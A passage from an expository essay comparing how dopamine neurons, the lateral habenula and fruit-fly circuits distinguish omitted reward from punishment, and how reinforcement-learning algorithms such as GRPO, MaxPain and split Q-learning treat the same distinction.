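| Salty or bitter liquid | −70 to −110 (a stronger bitter liquid, −200) | 134 | 43% | 65% |
| Air puff | −70 to −110 | 87 | 34% | 73% |
| Loud sound | 0 | 31 | 48% | 60% |
| Moderate sound | 0 (assumed) | 14 | 36% | 41% |

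The first three rows fit a single scale of value, on which missing juice and a nasty taste are both bad. *Diversity and Homogeneity in Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons* (Fiorillo, Yun and Song, 2013) also reports that cells suppressed more by an air puff tended to be suppressed more when juice was omitted (r = 0.60). The correlation between responses to omission and responses to the unpleasant liquids was weaker (r = 0.38).

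If the dopamine neurons placed all events on a single scale of value, a sound worth nothing should leave their firing rate unchanged, but the sounds suppressed firing at least as much as the air puff did. Fiorillo and colleagues propose that the neurons respond to the absence of reward. A thirsty monkey in a laboratory would then be slightly disappointed by any sound or puff that comes without juice. On this account, the puff resembles an omitted reward because it partly is one, and the neurons do not register its unpleasantness at all.

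According to Medical Xpress' *Two dimensions of value* (2013), Fiorillo argued more broadly in *Science* the same year that the brain represents reward and aversiveness separately, rather than as two ends of one continuum. This would require separate signals for gains, losses, danger and safety. Dopamine would signal gains, and he suggested that serotonin, norepinephrine and acetylcholine might carry the other three. The brain would then register a lost reward with the loss signal and harm with the danger signal.

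The argument depends heavily on the sounds, which Fiorillo and colleagues tested in only one monkey. They concede that the loud sound may have been unpleasant when it came as a surprise. The moderate sound is less likely to have been unpleasant, but they tested it on only 14 cells. Each event also had its own block of trials without juice, so it is not obvious why the monkey would have expected juice.

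The cells are also poorly suited to showing how bad something is. They fire only about three times a second at rest, so a strong punisher has little room to suppress them more than a weak one does. A more concentrated bitter liquid did seem to suppress them more, but the two liquids may also have differed as rewards. The weaker one may have had some appeal as water, because the same monkey even chose salty water over nothing at the start of some days.

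### Are there two kinds of dopamine neuron?

Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) had reached a different conclusion in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*. They recorded from 103 dopamine neurons in two monkeys while showing them pictures that signaled a 0, 50 or 100% chance of juice or, in separate blocks, of a puff of air in the face.

| Event | Neurons that fired less | Neurons that fired more | No clear change |
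|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that always led to a puff | 24 | 38 | 41 |
| Puff without warning | 47 | 11 | 45 |

The cells that fired less after an unannounced puff also tended to fire less when expected juice did not come and more when an expected puff did not come, as they would if reward and harm were on a single scale. The cells that fired more after a puff did not respond to omissions. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that such cells may signal that something important is happening, good or bad. If so, harm and lost reward share one dopamine signal, but harm also has another that lost reward lacks.

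Fiorillo and colleagues doubt that any of these cells respond to unpleasantness. Matsumoto and Hikosaka used blinking to judge how unpleasant the puff was, but the monkeys may have blinked without minding it much, and the increase in firing may have been the early response to any forceful event. Fiorillo and colleagues also argue that the picture that never led to a puff was a poor standard of comparison, because the monkeys also saw it in the juice blocks, where it meant no juice. It may therefore have had a lower value for them than a picture that predicted a mild puff. They propose reanalysing the data without that picture, using only later responses and including every cell.

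That would be a useful check, but their own sample has a gap too. They acknowledge that their method probably missed many of the dopamine neurons that connect to the cortex and to regions involved in emotion, and those neurons might respond to harm differently.

A study of mice is harder to reconcile with separate dimensions for reward and harm. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, found that when rewards were scarce, unpleasant events inhibited most of the dopamine neurons they recorded. When one odour predicted both a reward and a punisher, the cells' response to it matched the combined value of the two. If the cells registered only reward, the punisher should not have affected their response unless it made the reward itself less valuable. This is good evidence that at least some dopamine neurons signal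 reward and harm on one scale.

When rewards were plentiful, the cells also developed a brief early burst of firing to unpleasant events, which hid the inhibition. This may be one reason laboratories have disagreed, because averaging over the burst and the later dip could give either an increase or a decrease in firing.

### A shared signal in the lateral habenula

The best candidate for a shared signal is in the lateral habenula, a small brain structure that can inhibit dopamine neurons. In *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, Sosa, Mata-Luévanos and Buenrostro-Jáuregui (2021) list four things that activate it: unpleasant events, signals for those events, unexpected omissions of reward, and signals that reward will be omitted. It should therefore respond to both a signal for shock and a signal for no food, which behavioural experiments have tried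 to substitute for each other.

Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons* (2017) that bitter tastes, pain and attacks by other mice strongly excited neurons in the mouse habenula. Sugar inhibited these cells, and their activity often rebounded afterwards, much as Solomon and Corbit's theory would predict for the end of a pleasure. A signal for something unpleasant began to excite the cells after only a few trials, while a signal for sugar took much more training to inhibit them and did so only if sugar reliably followed.

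The habenula also affects what animals do. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2011), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Primate Lateral Habenula Suppresses Saccadic Eye Movement*, stimulated the habenula whenever a monkey looked in one direction but not the other. The monkey became slower to look in the direction that led to stimulation. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Punishment* reports that stimulating the pathway from the habenula to the dopamine neurons is aversive and can work as a punisher. An omitted reward could therefore punish an action by activating this pathway. But an electrode makes many cells fire at once, and an omission may excite too few cells, or excite them too weakly, to have the same effect.

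Even if lost reward and harm both excite the habenula, the brain may evaluate them separately first. Hong and Hikosaka (2013, *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei*) traced part of the monkey habenula's response to disappointing rewards to cells at the border of the globus pallidus, a region involved in movement and motivation. In mice, Lazaridis, Tzortzi and colleagues (2019, *A hypothalamus-habenula circuit controls aversion*) found that inputs from the hypothalamus carried negative value and those from the globus pallidus did not.

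Li, Pullmann and Jhou (2019), in *Valence-encoding in the lateral habenula arises from the entopeduncular region*, damaged the corresponding part of the pallidum in rats and found that the habenula responded less to foot shock, though some of the response remained. The pallidum thus seems to carry part of the signal for harm in rats, although the neighbouring hypothalamus may also have contributed. The findings above therefore do not establish that disappointment and harm reach the habenula by separate routes. To find out whether they do, someone would need to block each route in the same animals and test both an omitted reward and a shock.

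### Dopamine after a missing drink and after a puff

Dopamine neurons connect to many parts of the brain, and the amount of dopamine they release may change differently in each. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in four regions at once in seven thirsty mice, using a sensor that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. The mice learned that water followed a tone. On some later trials no water came, and on others a puff of air came instead.

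When the expected water did not come, dopamine fell in the dorsal striatum and the nucleus accumbens, which are both parts of the striatum, a region important for learning from reward. It rose in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. A puff without a tone raised dopamine in all four areas. In the striatum, the rise was smaller when the puff replaced expected water, apparently because the dip for missing water partly offset it.

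A single scale predicts the opposite, because a puff in place of water should lower dopamine in the striatum more than missing water alone. The mice did treat both outcomes as bad, licking less at the next tone after either one, and the effect of the puff lasted two trials. Yet dopamine fell below its starting level after both a puff and missing water in only 4 of the 50 recordings across all regions.

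Bouchard and colleagues explain the pattern with two components:

dopamine response = a × sensory intensity + b × prediction error

A puff is more forceful than a drop of water, so its sensory intensity term is larger. The weight on prediction error, b, was larger in the striatum than in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, where sensory intensity was relatively more important. The researchers first assigned the puff a negative prediction error, but the differences between regions hardly changed when they set that error to zero. Their conclusion about the regions therefore does not depend on whether dopamine registers the puff as bad.

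The rise after a puff might also have masked a dip that followed it, because the sensor's glow fades slowly. In a laboratory dish, the glow takes more than half a second to fade, whereas the monkeys' dopamine neurons switched from a burst to a dip within about a fifth of a second. The experimenters also did not measure how much water a mouse would give up to avoid the puff.

In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, an omitted reward and a puff both raised dopamine. Unexpected water also raised it, so a rise in these regions is not specific to bad events. Bouchard and colleagues note that dopamine changes more slowly there, which could make a brief fall hard to detect.

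### Punishing a pull or rewarding a pause

Omitting a reward may discourage an action without working as a punisher. Someone who stops checking an empty letterbox may prefer to save the walk. In *Non-action Learning*, Tanimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2020) proposed that doing nothing gives an animal a "covert reward" because it saves effort. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* used this idea to compare reward omission with a puff of air.

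The mice heard one of two tones and could then pull a lever for water. For five mice, a pull always brought water, but it also brought a puff of air near the eye 90% of the time after tone A and 10% of the time after tone B. For seven other mice there were no puffs, and a pull brought water 10% of the time after tone A and 90% of the time after tone B. Mice that did not pull got neither water nor a puff. Both groups learned to pull less after tone A.

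The experimenters then fitted seven learning models to each mouse's choices. The most complete one updates a value for pulling when the mouse pulls and a value for waiting when it waits:

new value of pulling = old value + rate × (water − punishment − old value)

new value of waiting = old value + rate × (saving − old value)

"Water" is what the water is worth to the mouse, and "saving" is the covert reward for waiting. "Punishment" is how bad the puff is or, for the omission group, how bad getting no water is. Forgetting moves the value of the option the mouse did not choose towards zero. The more the value of pulling exceeds that of waiting, the more likely the mouse is to pull. The simpler models leave out one or more of punishment, saving and forgetting.

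For the puff group, the complete model was best for all five mice on one statistical measure and for four on another that penalises extra terms more heavily. For the omission group, the model that kept saving and forgetting but left out punishment was best for six of the seven mice on the first measure and five on the second. Both models therefore include a reward for waiting, but only the puff group's model also includes a punishment for pulling.

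The result for the puff follows largely from the design. Those mice got water after every pull, so the model needs a punishment term to make pulling worth less after tone A than after tone B. The result for omission is harder to interpret, because punishing a pull and rewarding a pause can lead to the same choices. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| | Missing water is a punisher | Waiting is a reward |
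|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 3 |
| No water after a pull | −1 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 |
| Pulling minus waiting, tone A | (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 1) − 0 = −0.7 | (0.1 × 3) − 1 = −0.7 |
| Pulling minus waiting, tone B | (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 1) − 0 = 1.7 | (0.9 × 3) − 1 = 1.7 |
| Chance of pulling after tone A | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of pulling after tone B | 85% | 85% |

Once the values have settled, only forgetting can distinguish the two columns, because it moves unused values towards zero, and zero means something different in each column. Differences early in training might also help. When the experimenters simulated the omission group, the model with a punishment term reproduced the mice's choices about as well as the model without it. They preferred the model without it because it had fewer terms, which is a reasonable way to choose a model but weak evidence that omitting water does not punish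 a mouse.

Injecting muscimol, which silences nerve cells, into the medial prefrontal cortex provided better evidence of a difference. The puff group then pulled more often after tone A, while the omission group did not reliably change. The puff still jolted the mice's lever movements, so the mice could evidently feel it. Surprisingly, the model fit the puff group's change best by increasing the value of water rather than by making the puff less unpleasant.

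Even this difference may come from the tasks rather than the two kinds of bad outcome. A mouse in the puff group could always get water by pulling, so it had strong reasons both to pull and not to pull. In the omission group, a mouse had little to gain from pulling after tone A. So the prefrontal cortex may help to resolve conflict, which McNaughton and Gray's revised theory separates from fear. The experimenters cite earlier work in which silencing part of this region changed rats' choices only when a better reward came with a drawback. A fairer test would add a puff to water that came only some of the time and compare this with an omission that left the mouse in equal conflict.

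### When flies miss sugar

Fruit flies have some dopamine neurons that teach them to approach an odour and others that teach them to avoid it. This separation makes it easier to see whether omitting an expected reward or punishment involves the same neurons as delivering the opposite.

The clearest results come from experiments that omit an expected punishment. In *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, Felsenberg and colleagues trained flies to avoid an odour and then presented it without the punishment. The flies needed a group of dopamine neurons, some of which signal sugar and water, to lose their avoidance. Extinction also weakened the odour's effect on output neurons that promote avoidance, as sugar training does. *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila* (McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues,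 2021) likewise reports that omitted punishment activates dopamine neurons that signal reward.

Felsenberg and colleagues also studied flies that had learned to expect sugar with an odour (reviewed in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*). When the sugar no longer came, extinction recruited dopamine neurons through which flies normally learn to avoid odours. This is some of the most direct evidence that losing a reward can engage some of the same neurons as punishment.

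The flies seem to keep the original memory. Springer and Nawrot (2021), in *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning*, describe evidence that a second memory of the opposite kind forms elsewhere in the same brain region and coexists with the first. Their model has separate pathways for reward and punishment that inhibit each other, as Konorski proposed for mammals.

But the omission may reach the punishment neurons by a different route than a shock does. Felsenberg and colleagues propose that punishment training changes the balance among output neurons, so that the odour later drives the neurons for reward. If omitted sugar works in a similar way, a fly could learn to avoid the odour without any neuron registering the missing sugar as harm. Mammals may not use the same arrangement, since many of their dopamine neurons respond to both reward and omission, changing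 their firing in opposite directions.

### Brain scans of disappointed people

In rats, the amygdala, known for its role in fear, also helps produce the reaction to a reduced reward. Green and colleagues report that silencing its central part disrupted the drop in drinking after a switch to weaker sucrose, and that injecting the sedative diazepam into the amygdala abolished the drop. But the amygdala contains many kinds of cell, and fear and disappointment could depend on different ones. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens also fell after the switch to weaker sucrose, as it did when Bouchard's mice did not get the water they expected. The hippocampus matters for only some effects of a loss. Disrupting it did not affect the drop in drinking but stopped rats from abandoning a lever whose reward had shrunk.

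Human brain scans are even less precise because each point in an image combines the activity of many cells. According to Green and colleagues, leaving out an expected reward tends to increase activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and to reduce it in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex. Withholding an expected sip of orange juice also activates the habenula, which fits the recordings from monkeys.

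Few studies, however, have isolated the brain's response to an omitted reward. Experimenters usually want to know how the brain responds to getting a reward, so they subtract activity on trials without a reward from activity on trials with one. This treats the omission as a neutral baseline. Suppose activity in one region rises by 2 for a reward and does not change for an omission, while activity in another rises by 1 for a reward and falls by 1 for an omission. The subtraction gives 2 for both regions, although only the second responds to the omission.

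*The Neural Correlates of Cued Reward Omission* describes a way to study the loss more directly, by training people with a signal that predicts the omission of a reward. The paper also describes another difficulty. Dopamine affects large areas of the brain, so a scan may show that a region responds to a disappointing outcome without showing whether it helps produce the dopamine signal or merely reacts to it.

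Many experiments on frustration in people also take something away instead of withholding it. In one common task, people receive false feedback that they have lost money on 60% of the trials they answered correctly. Such a loss may be closer to a punisher than to an empty food cup. The insula and cingulate cortex also become more active when other players leave someone out of a computer ball game, and the cingulate responds to mistakes and conflicting instructions too. Activity in these regions after both a missed reward and a painful shock would therefore be weak evidence that the two are equivalent. A more useful experiment would measure the value of a shock in money for each person, as Fiorillo did with juice for his monkeys, and compare the shock with an omission of the same value and with an outcome that the person neither wanted nor feared.

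## Do artificial learners distinguish lost reward from harm?

A programmer can decide how bad a lost reward is for a computer program, whereas an experimenter has to find out how bad an empty cup is for a rat. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent chooses actions, gets a number after each one and learns which actions bring higher numbers. Programmers call all of these numbers rewards, even the negative ones. A robot might get 1 for delivering a parcel, 0 for delivering nothing and −1 for hitting a wall. The 0 is a lost reward if the robot expected to deliver the parcel, and the −1 is a punisher.

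Some artificial agents learn exactly the same thing from a lost reward as from a punisher, while others learn different things from the two, often for reasons that have little to do with harm.

### Right and wrong answers

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a method called GRPO as the foundation for several later ones. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average:

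update = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary. A positive update makes the model more likely to repeat an answer, and a negative update makes it less likely. The table shows a group with three right answers and one wrong one.

| Scoring | Scores | Average | Update for each right answer | Update for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
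| Reward right answers | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Penalise wrong answers | 0, 0, 0, −1 | −0.25 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The model changes the same way under both schemes. The average works like an expectation, so a score of 0 in a group that averages 0.75 has the same effect as a penalty. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, whether each scores 0 or −1.

The two schemes differ if the method uses the raw scores and leaves out the average. Rewards then only strengthen right answers, and penalties only weaken wrong ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the two. (Here "negative reinforcement" means penalties, but in psychology it means rewarding an action by removing something unpleasant.) Training only on right answers made the model more accurate when it had one attempt at a problem, but it also made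 its answers less varied and made it less likely to find a right answer in many attempts. Training only on wrong answers improved its results with both few attempts and many.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can try three methods on a problem, two of them correct. The table shows the effect of one update, at a learning rate of 1, using a standard policy-gradient rule, which adjusts the model's tendency to choose each method.

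| | Common correct method | Rare correct method | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| After a reward for the common correct method | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| After a penalty for the wrong method | 68% | 20% | 12% |

The percentages have to add up to 100, so rewarding one correct method takes some probability from the other correct method. Penalising the wrong method frees probability for both correct methods, and most of it goes to the one the model was already more likely to use. The effect of a penalty should therefore depend on what a model can do before training. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) made the same comparison in three models: one specialised in mathematics, one general, and one trained on another model's answers.

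Wrong answers also differ in how much a model can learn from them, even though a plausible mistake and an absurd one can both score −1. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* reversed the reward to train a model to write plausible reasoning that led to wrong answers. It then used these answers as examples of what to avoid, and reports that models learn better from plausible mistakes.

This research shows that learning from failures differs from learning from successes. It does not show that a penalty differs from a missing reward, because the same wrong answer can get the same update whether it is penalized or just goes unrewarded.

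### When adding a constant changes nothing

Many agents learn the value of each situation, which is the total reward they can expect from then on. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts 81% as much. Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task therefore adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c ÷ (1 − γ), to every value.

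Suppose a robot can do one of two jobs forever. One takes away 1 point at each step and the other takes away 2, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 their values are −10 and −20. If the programmer adds 3 to every reward, the jobs instead give 2 points and 1 point per step, and their values become 20 and 10. The robot still prefers the same job by the same margin, although every punishment has become a reward.

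Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that adding a constant in this way leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. It also leaves the prediction error unchanged once the agent has learned the new values. If V is the old value of the present situation and V′ that of the next one, the new error is:

(reward + c) + γ × (V′ + c ÷ (1 − γ)) − (V + c ÷ (1 − γ)) = reward + γV′ − V

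The terms with c cancel out. The agent would react to the change only while its values were out of date, much as a rat reacts to weaker sucrose for a few days.

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) make the same point about an agent that already knows how its environment gives out rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change what this agent does, but reversing the sign of every reward generally would. Its choices depend on which outcomes are better and by how much, not on which rewards are above zero.

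### When adding a constant changes the best action

Whether a reward is above or below zero matters once the agent can stop. In Alexander and Hutter's example, a player should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars. Subtracting a dollar from each payment turns it into a machine that always pays between −1 and 0 dollars, which the player should leave immediately.

The same thing can happen when one course of action merely takes longer than another. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in one step by scraping past a wall, which loses it 2 points, or in three steps by a clear path, losing 1 point per step. The task ends at the charger, and there is no discounting.

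| | Scrape past the wall | Take the clear path | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −2 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | Scrape past the wall |
| 1 added to every reward | −1 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | Take the clear path |

The scrape is still 1 point worse than an ordinary step, but the best action changes because the robot now collects the extra point three times on the clear path and only once by the wall. If the task instead always lasted three steps, and the robot also got the extra point for each step it spent waiting at the charger, scraping past the wall would again be better, with a total of 1 point compared with 0 for the clear path.

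Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, notes that an agent able to end its own existence cannot learn from experience what death is worth, because nothing follows it. Whether the agent chooses death therefore depends on the value the programmer gave death at the start. If that value is 0, an agent whose life is full of negative rewards will seek death. Alexander and Hutter describe a similar effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers many possible environments at once. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes AIXI's behaviour, and one interpretation is that AIXI allows for the possibility of dying.

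*ROSARL* (2023) describes a task in which an agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 points at each step and should stay out of lava. Suppose that the lava ends the task with no penalty beyond the missed goal. An agent 15 steps from the goal would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by walking there, but only −0.1 by stepping into lava beside it. Losing the reward is not enough to keep this agent out of the lava, so the programmer has to add a penalty. While the agent learns, the method in *ROSARL* estimates how large that penalty has to be, so that the programmer doesn't have to guess.

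Zero also matters if the agent's estimate for every untried option is 0. Suppose an agent always pulls whichever of two levers has the higher estimate, then corrects half of the error in that estimate. If the levers pay 1 and 2 and the agent happens to try the worse one first, its estimate for that lever rises to 0.5, so it never tries the other. If 3 is subtracted from both rewards, the levers pay −2 and −1, and the estimate for the worse lever falls to −1. The agent then tries the better lever, whose estimate falls only to −0.5, and stays with it from then on.

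Daswani and Leike give an example in which an agent's behavior depends only on its starting estimate. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or lose 1 point to move to a place where it can get 2 points at every step. It never moves if its first estimate of the value of moving is slightly below 0, but it moves and does well if that estimate is slightly above 0. In both examples, the assumed value of 0 acts as an expectation. A punisher makes the agent try other options because the result is worse than expected, and a smaller reward than expected would have the same effect.

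### Omission and harm in one task

Adding a constant to every reward cannot make 0 and −1 equal if both occur in the same task. Suppose a language model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting that it does not know and −1 for a wrong answer. For scores of 1, 1, 0 and −1, the GRPO formula gives updates of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The model learns to avoid wrong answers more strongly than it learns to avoid admitting that it does not know. But the two negative updates differ only in size, as they would for a small penalty and a large one.

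*Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that withholding a reward cannot replace a penalty when safety is at stake. In its example, a self-driving car gets 10 points for reaching its destination and 5 for stopping at a red light. If running the light earns nothing, the car may not learn that doing so is dangerous. The argument is unconvincing as it stands, because the car scores 5 points more by stopping, just as it would if stopping earned nothing and running the light lost 5 points.

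A better reason to prefer the penalty is that a reward for stopping makes red lights attractive if the car can choose its route. A route with three red lights would earn 10 + 15 = 25 points, and a route with none would earn only 10. With a penalty for running a light, a car that stops at every red light would earn 10 on either route. Tomasik takes a similar example from the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, in which an agent rewarded for escaping injury would seek out danger in order to escape it.

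Rewarding an agent for avoiding harm is therefore not the same as penalizing it for harm when the agent controls how often it is at risk. This difference would disappear if the programmer took 5 points from the car whenever it came to a red light and returned them if it stopped. Points on a single scale can represent the difference between safety and a prize, but only if the programmer assigns them that way.

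### Two channels that add up to one

Some programmers give an agent separate predictions of reward and harm, but this does not necessarily change how the agent behaves. The table applies the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, to the blocking experiment in which a signal for no food appears with a new signal and a shock follows. Each prediction is updated using only its own error.

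| | Reward channel | Harm channel | Sum of the channels | Single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the signal for no food | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Outcome | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Error | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Change in the new signal | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The harm channel learns as much about the new signal as it would without the signal for no food. But the reward channel has a positive prediction error, because it predicted a loss of food when no food was due. When the agent adds the two channels' values to choose an action, the new signal is worth only −0.1, the same as on a single scale. An experimenter would therefore see blocking in the agent's choices, but not in a defensive response that depended only on the harm channel.

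Using separate channels changes a program's choices only if the program treats the channels differently. It might use different assumptions about the future for each channel, give them different weights, or limit one of them.

### Predicting the worst case

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, designed MaxPain, an algorithm that makes one set of predictions for positive rewards, assuming the best case, and another for punishers, assuming the worst. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step towards a drop or away from it, loses 1 point if it falls, and has a γ of 0.9. The table shows how much harm the robot predicts from one step towards the drop.

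| Distance from the drop | Assuming the best action afterwards | Assuming the worst action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1 | −1 |
| 2 steps | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 steps | 0 | −0.81 |

If the robot assumes that it will always act well later, only the last step looks dangerous, but if it assumes the worst, the whole corridor looks dangerous. Assuming the worst is useful early in training, when the robot often tries actions at random. Elfwing and Seymour tested the algorithm in a grid of squares and in a task with a simulated car on a hill, and report that it learned much faster at first and behaved much more safely.

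An omitted reward has no effect on MaxPain's predictions of harm. If a food signal stops leading to food, the prediction of reward falls to 0, but the prediction of harm doesn't change because there was no punisher. In the average-reward model by Daw and colleagues, by contrast, a missing reward excites the aversive channel just as a shock does. MaxPain also has no counterpart to Amsel's frustration. When it chooses an action, however, it combines the two predictions into one value, so a strong enough prediction of reward can outweigh any prediction of harm.

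Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested how much the worst-case assumption matters by using a setting that moves gradually from the best case, through the average, to the worst case. In two simple simulated tasks, punishers affected the values of earlier situations properly only when the setting was on the worst-case side of the average.

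In these versions, the two channels learn mostly on their own. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let them influence each other. Each channel produces a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and uses the other's policy as its starting point:

probability of an action ∝ probability under the pain-avoiding policy × e^(η × predicted reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and η sets how much predicted reward counts. Suppose predicted reward alone would favour a shortcut over a detour by 3 to 1, so that the robot took the shortcut 75% of the time. If the pain-avoiding policy gives the shortcut 20% and the detour 80%, the proportions become 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the robot takes the shortcut only 43% of the time.

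This is closer to Konorski's idea of two opposing systems, but it is not quite mutual inhibition. The pain-avoiding policy steers the search for reward away from danger, and the reward-seeking policy focuses predictions of harm on the places where the robot is likely to go. Losing a reward can therefore change which dangers the robot learns about, but the loss itself does not count as harm.

The influence can also cause problems. In a simulated maze, the reward-seeking policy became confident too early and kept information about collisions from spreading, so the agent took risky shortcuts. Mixing each policy with random choice, so that neither could dominate, made the agent safer.

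The researchers then compared four algorithms on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with 5 points for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. DQN, a standard single-scale algorithm, took the longest paths and collided most. The 2024 version of the two-channel algorithm took efficient paths, but its collision rate varied more than the new version's. The new version learned slightly more slowly at first. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for its best settings in these experiments but took the other algorithms' settings from earlier work. Another single-scale algorithm, which averages over possible actions, took longer paths than the two-channel algorithms but also had far fewer collisions than DQN, so separate channels are not the only way to reduce collisions.

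### Different weights for gains and losses

Split Q-learning also has separate predictions, but it assumes the best case in both channels. Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019), in *A Story of Two Streams*, update the reward channel with this rule, and the harm channel with another of the same form:

new value = memory × old value + rate × (weight × reward + γ × best next value − old value)

The reward and harm channels each have their own memory setting and weight. A channel with its memory set to 1 keeps what it has learned, and a lower setting makes it forget. The agent chooses an action by adding the values from the two channels. Lin and colleagues chose settings loosely inspired by psychiatric and neurological conditions. Their "chronic pain" agent remembers harm fully but forgets half of its past rewards and counts new rewards at half their size. This agent would respond quite differently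 to an omitted reward and a punisher of the same size.

This agent can overestimate how well it will do because each channel uses its own best case. Suppose the next room has one lever that gives food worth 1 and a shock bad enough to cancel it out, and another lever that does nothing. The reward channel predicts 1, based on pressing the first lever, and the harm channel predicts 0, based on pressing the second. The total is 1, although the agent cannot do better than 0 in that room.

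Even so, Lin and colleagues report that their split agents did better than standard ones on simulated tasks, on data from a gambling task and in the video game Pac-Man, where MaxPain did poorly. The best assumption about the future seems to depend on the task, so these results are weak evidence about why animals might have separate systems.

### A model of the animal brain

Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) built the model in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* to explain recordings from animals. It has separate pathways for rewards and punishers, and these pathways inhibit each other in the amygdala. It also predicts each kind of outcome, such as food, water, shock or nausea, separately.

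For each outcome, the model has some units that learn to predict that it will occur and others that learn to predict that it will not. The second group can learn only when the model already predicts the outcome to some degree. The model therefore distinguishes omission from plain absence by design, since a missing pellet produces no learning unless the model had predicted one.

The pathways come together in the lateral habenula and the dopamine neurons, where an omitted reward and a punisher both cause a dip in dopamine. After long training in the model, a reward that arrives as predicted produces no burst of dopamine, but a predicted punisher still produces some dip. Omitting a punisher produces only a weak burst. Mollick and colleagues argue that an animal should keep learning to avoid harm even when it knows the harm is coming. They built these differences into the model to match earlier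 recordings, so the model shows that the differences are compatible with the rest of the theory but is not independent evidence for them.

In a 2003 experiment by Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz, a signal for no reward, presented alone, made dopamine neurons fire less, much as a signal for something unpleasant does. If the signal predicted something bad, the neurons should then have fired more when nothing bad happened, as they do to a modest extent when an expected punisher fails to come. The experimenters looked for this increase and did not find it. The signal seems to have the same value as a signal for harm without predicting a harmful event.

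The model simulates conditioning and does not choose between actions, so it leaves open how an animal weighs food against shock.

### Harm as a limit

Programmers can also keep harm out of the reward total. Wang and Uchibe contrast their approach with safe reinforcement learning, which commonly measures harm separately and trains the agent to maximise reward while keeping harm within a limit. Suppose a delivery robot may have at most one collision in 100 trips. One route earns 10 points a trip with a collision rate of 0.5%, and another earns 1,000 points with a rate of 2%. The robot has to take the first route, however many points the second one earns. If each collision instead subtracted 100 points from the total, the routes would be worth 9.5 and 998 points a trip on average, and the robot would take the second.

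Of the designs described here, only this one does not let reward offset harm. A missed delivery does not count towards the limit, however valuable it was. In practice the separation is often less strict, because a common way to solve such problems is to turn harm back into a penalty on reward and raise that penalty until the agent stays within the limit.

| Design | Separate predictions | Mutual inhibition | Response to omission and harm | One number at choice |
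|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | No | No | Differs only in amount | Yes |
| MaxPain | Yes | No | Omission lowers predicted reward, and harm raises predicted harm | Yes |
| The 2026 version by Wang and Uchibe | Yes | Partly, as each policy steers the other | As in MaxPain | Yes |
| Split Q-learning | Yes | No | As in MaxPain, with separate weights and memories | Yes |
| The model by Mollick and colleagues | Yes, for each kind of outcome | Yes | Both lower dopamine, but only harm still does so when fully predicted | Makes no choices |
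| Constrained learning | Yes | No | Only harm counts towards the limit | No, unless the cost becomes a penalty |

### Does a standard agent lack anything real?

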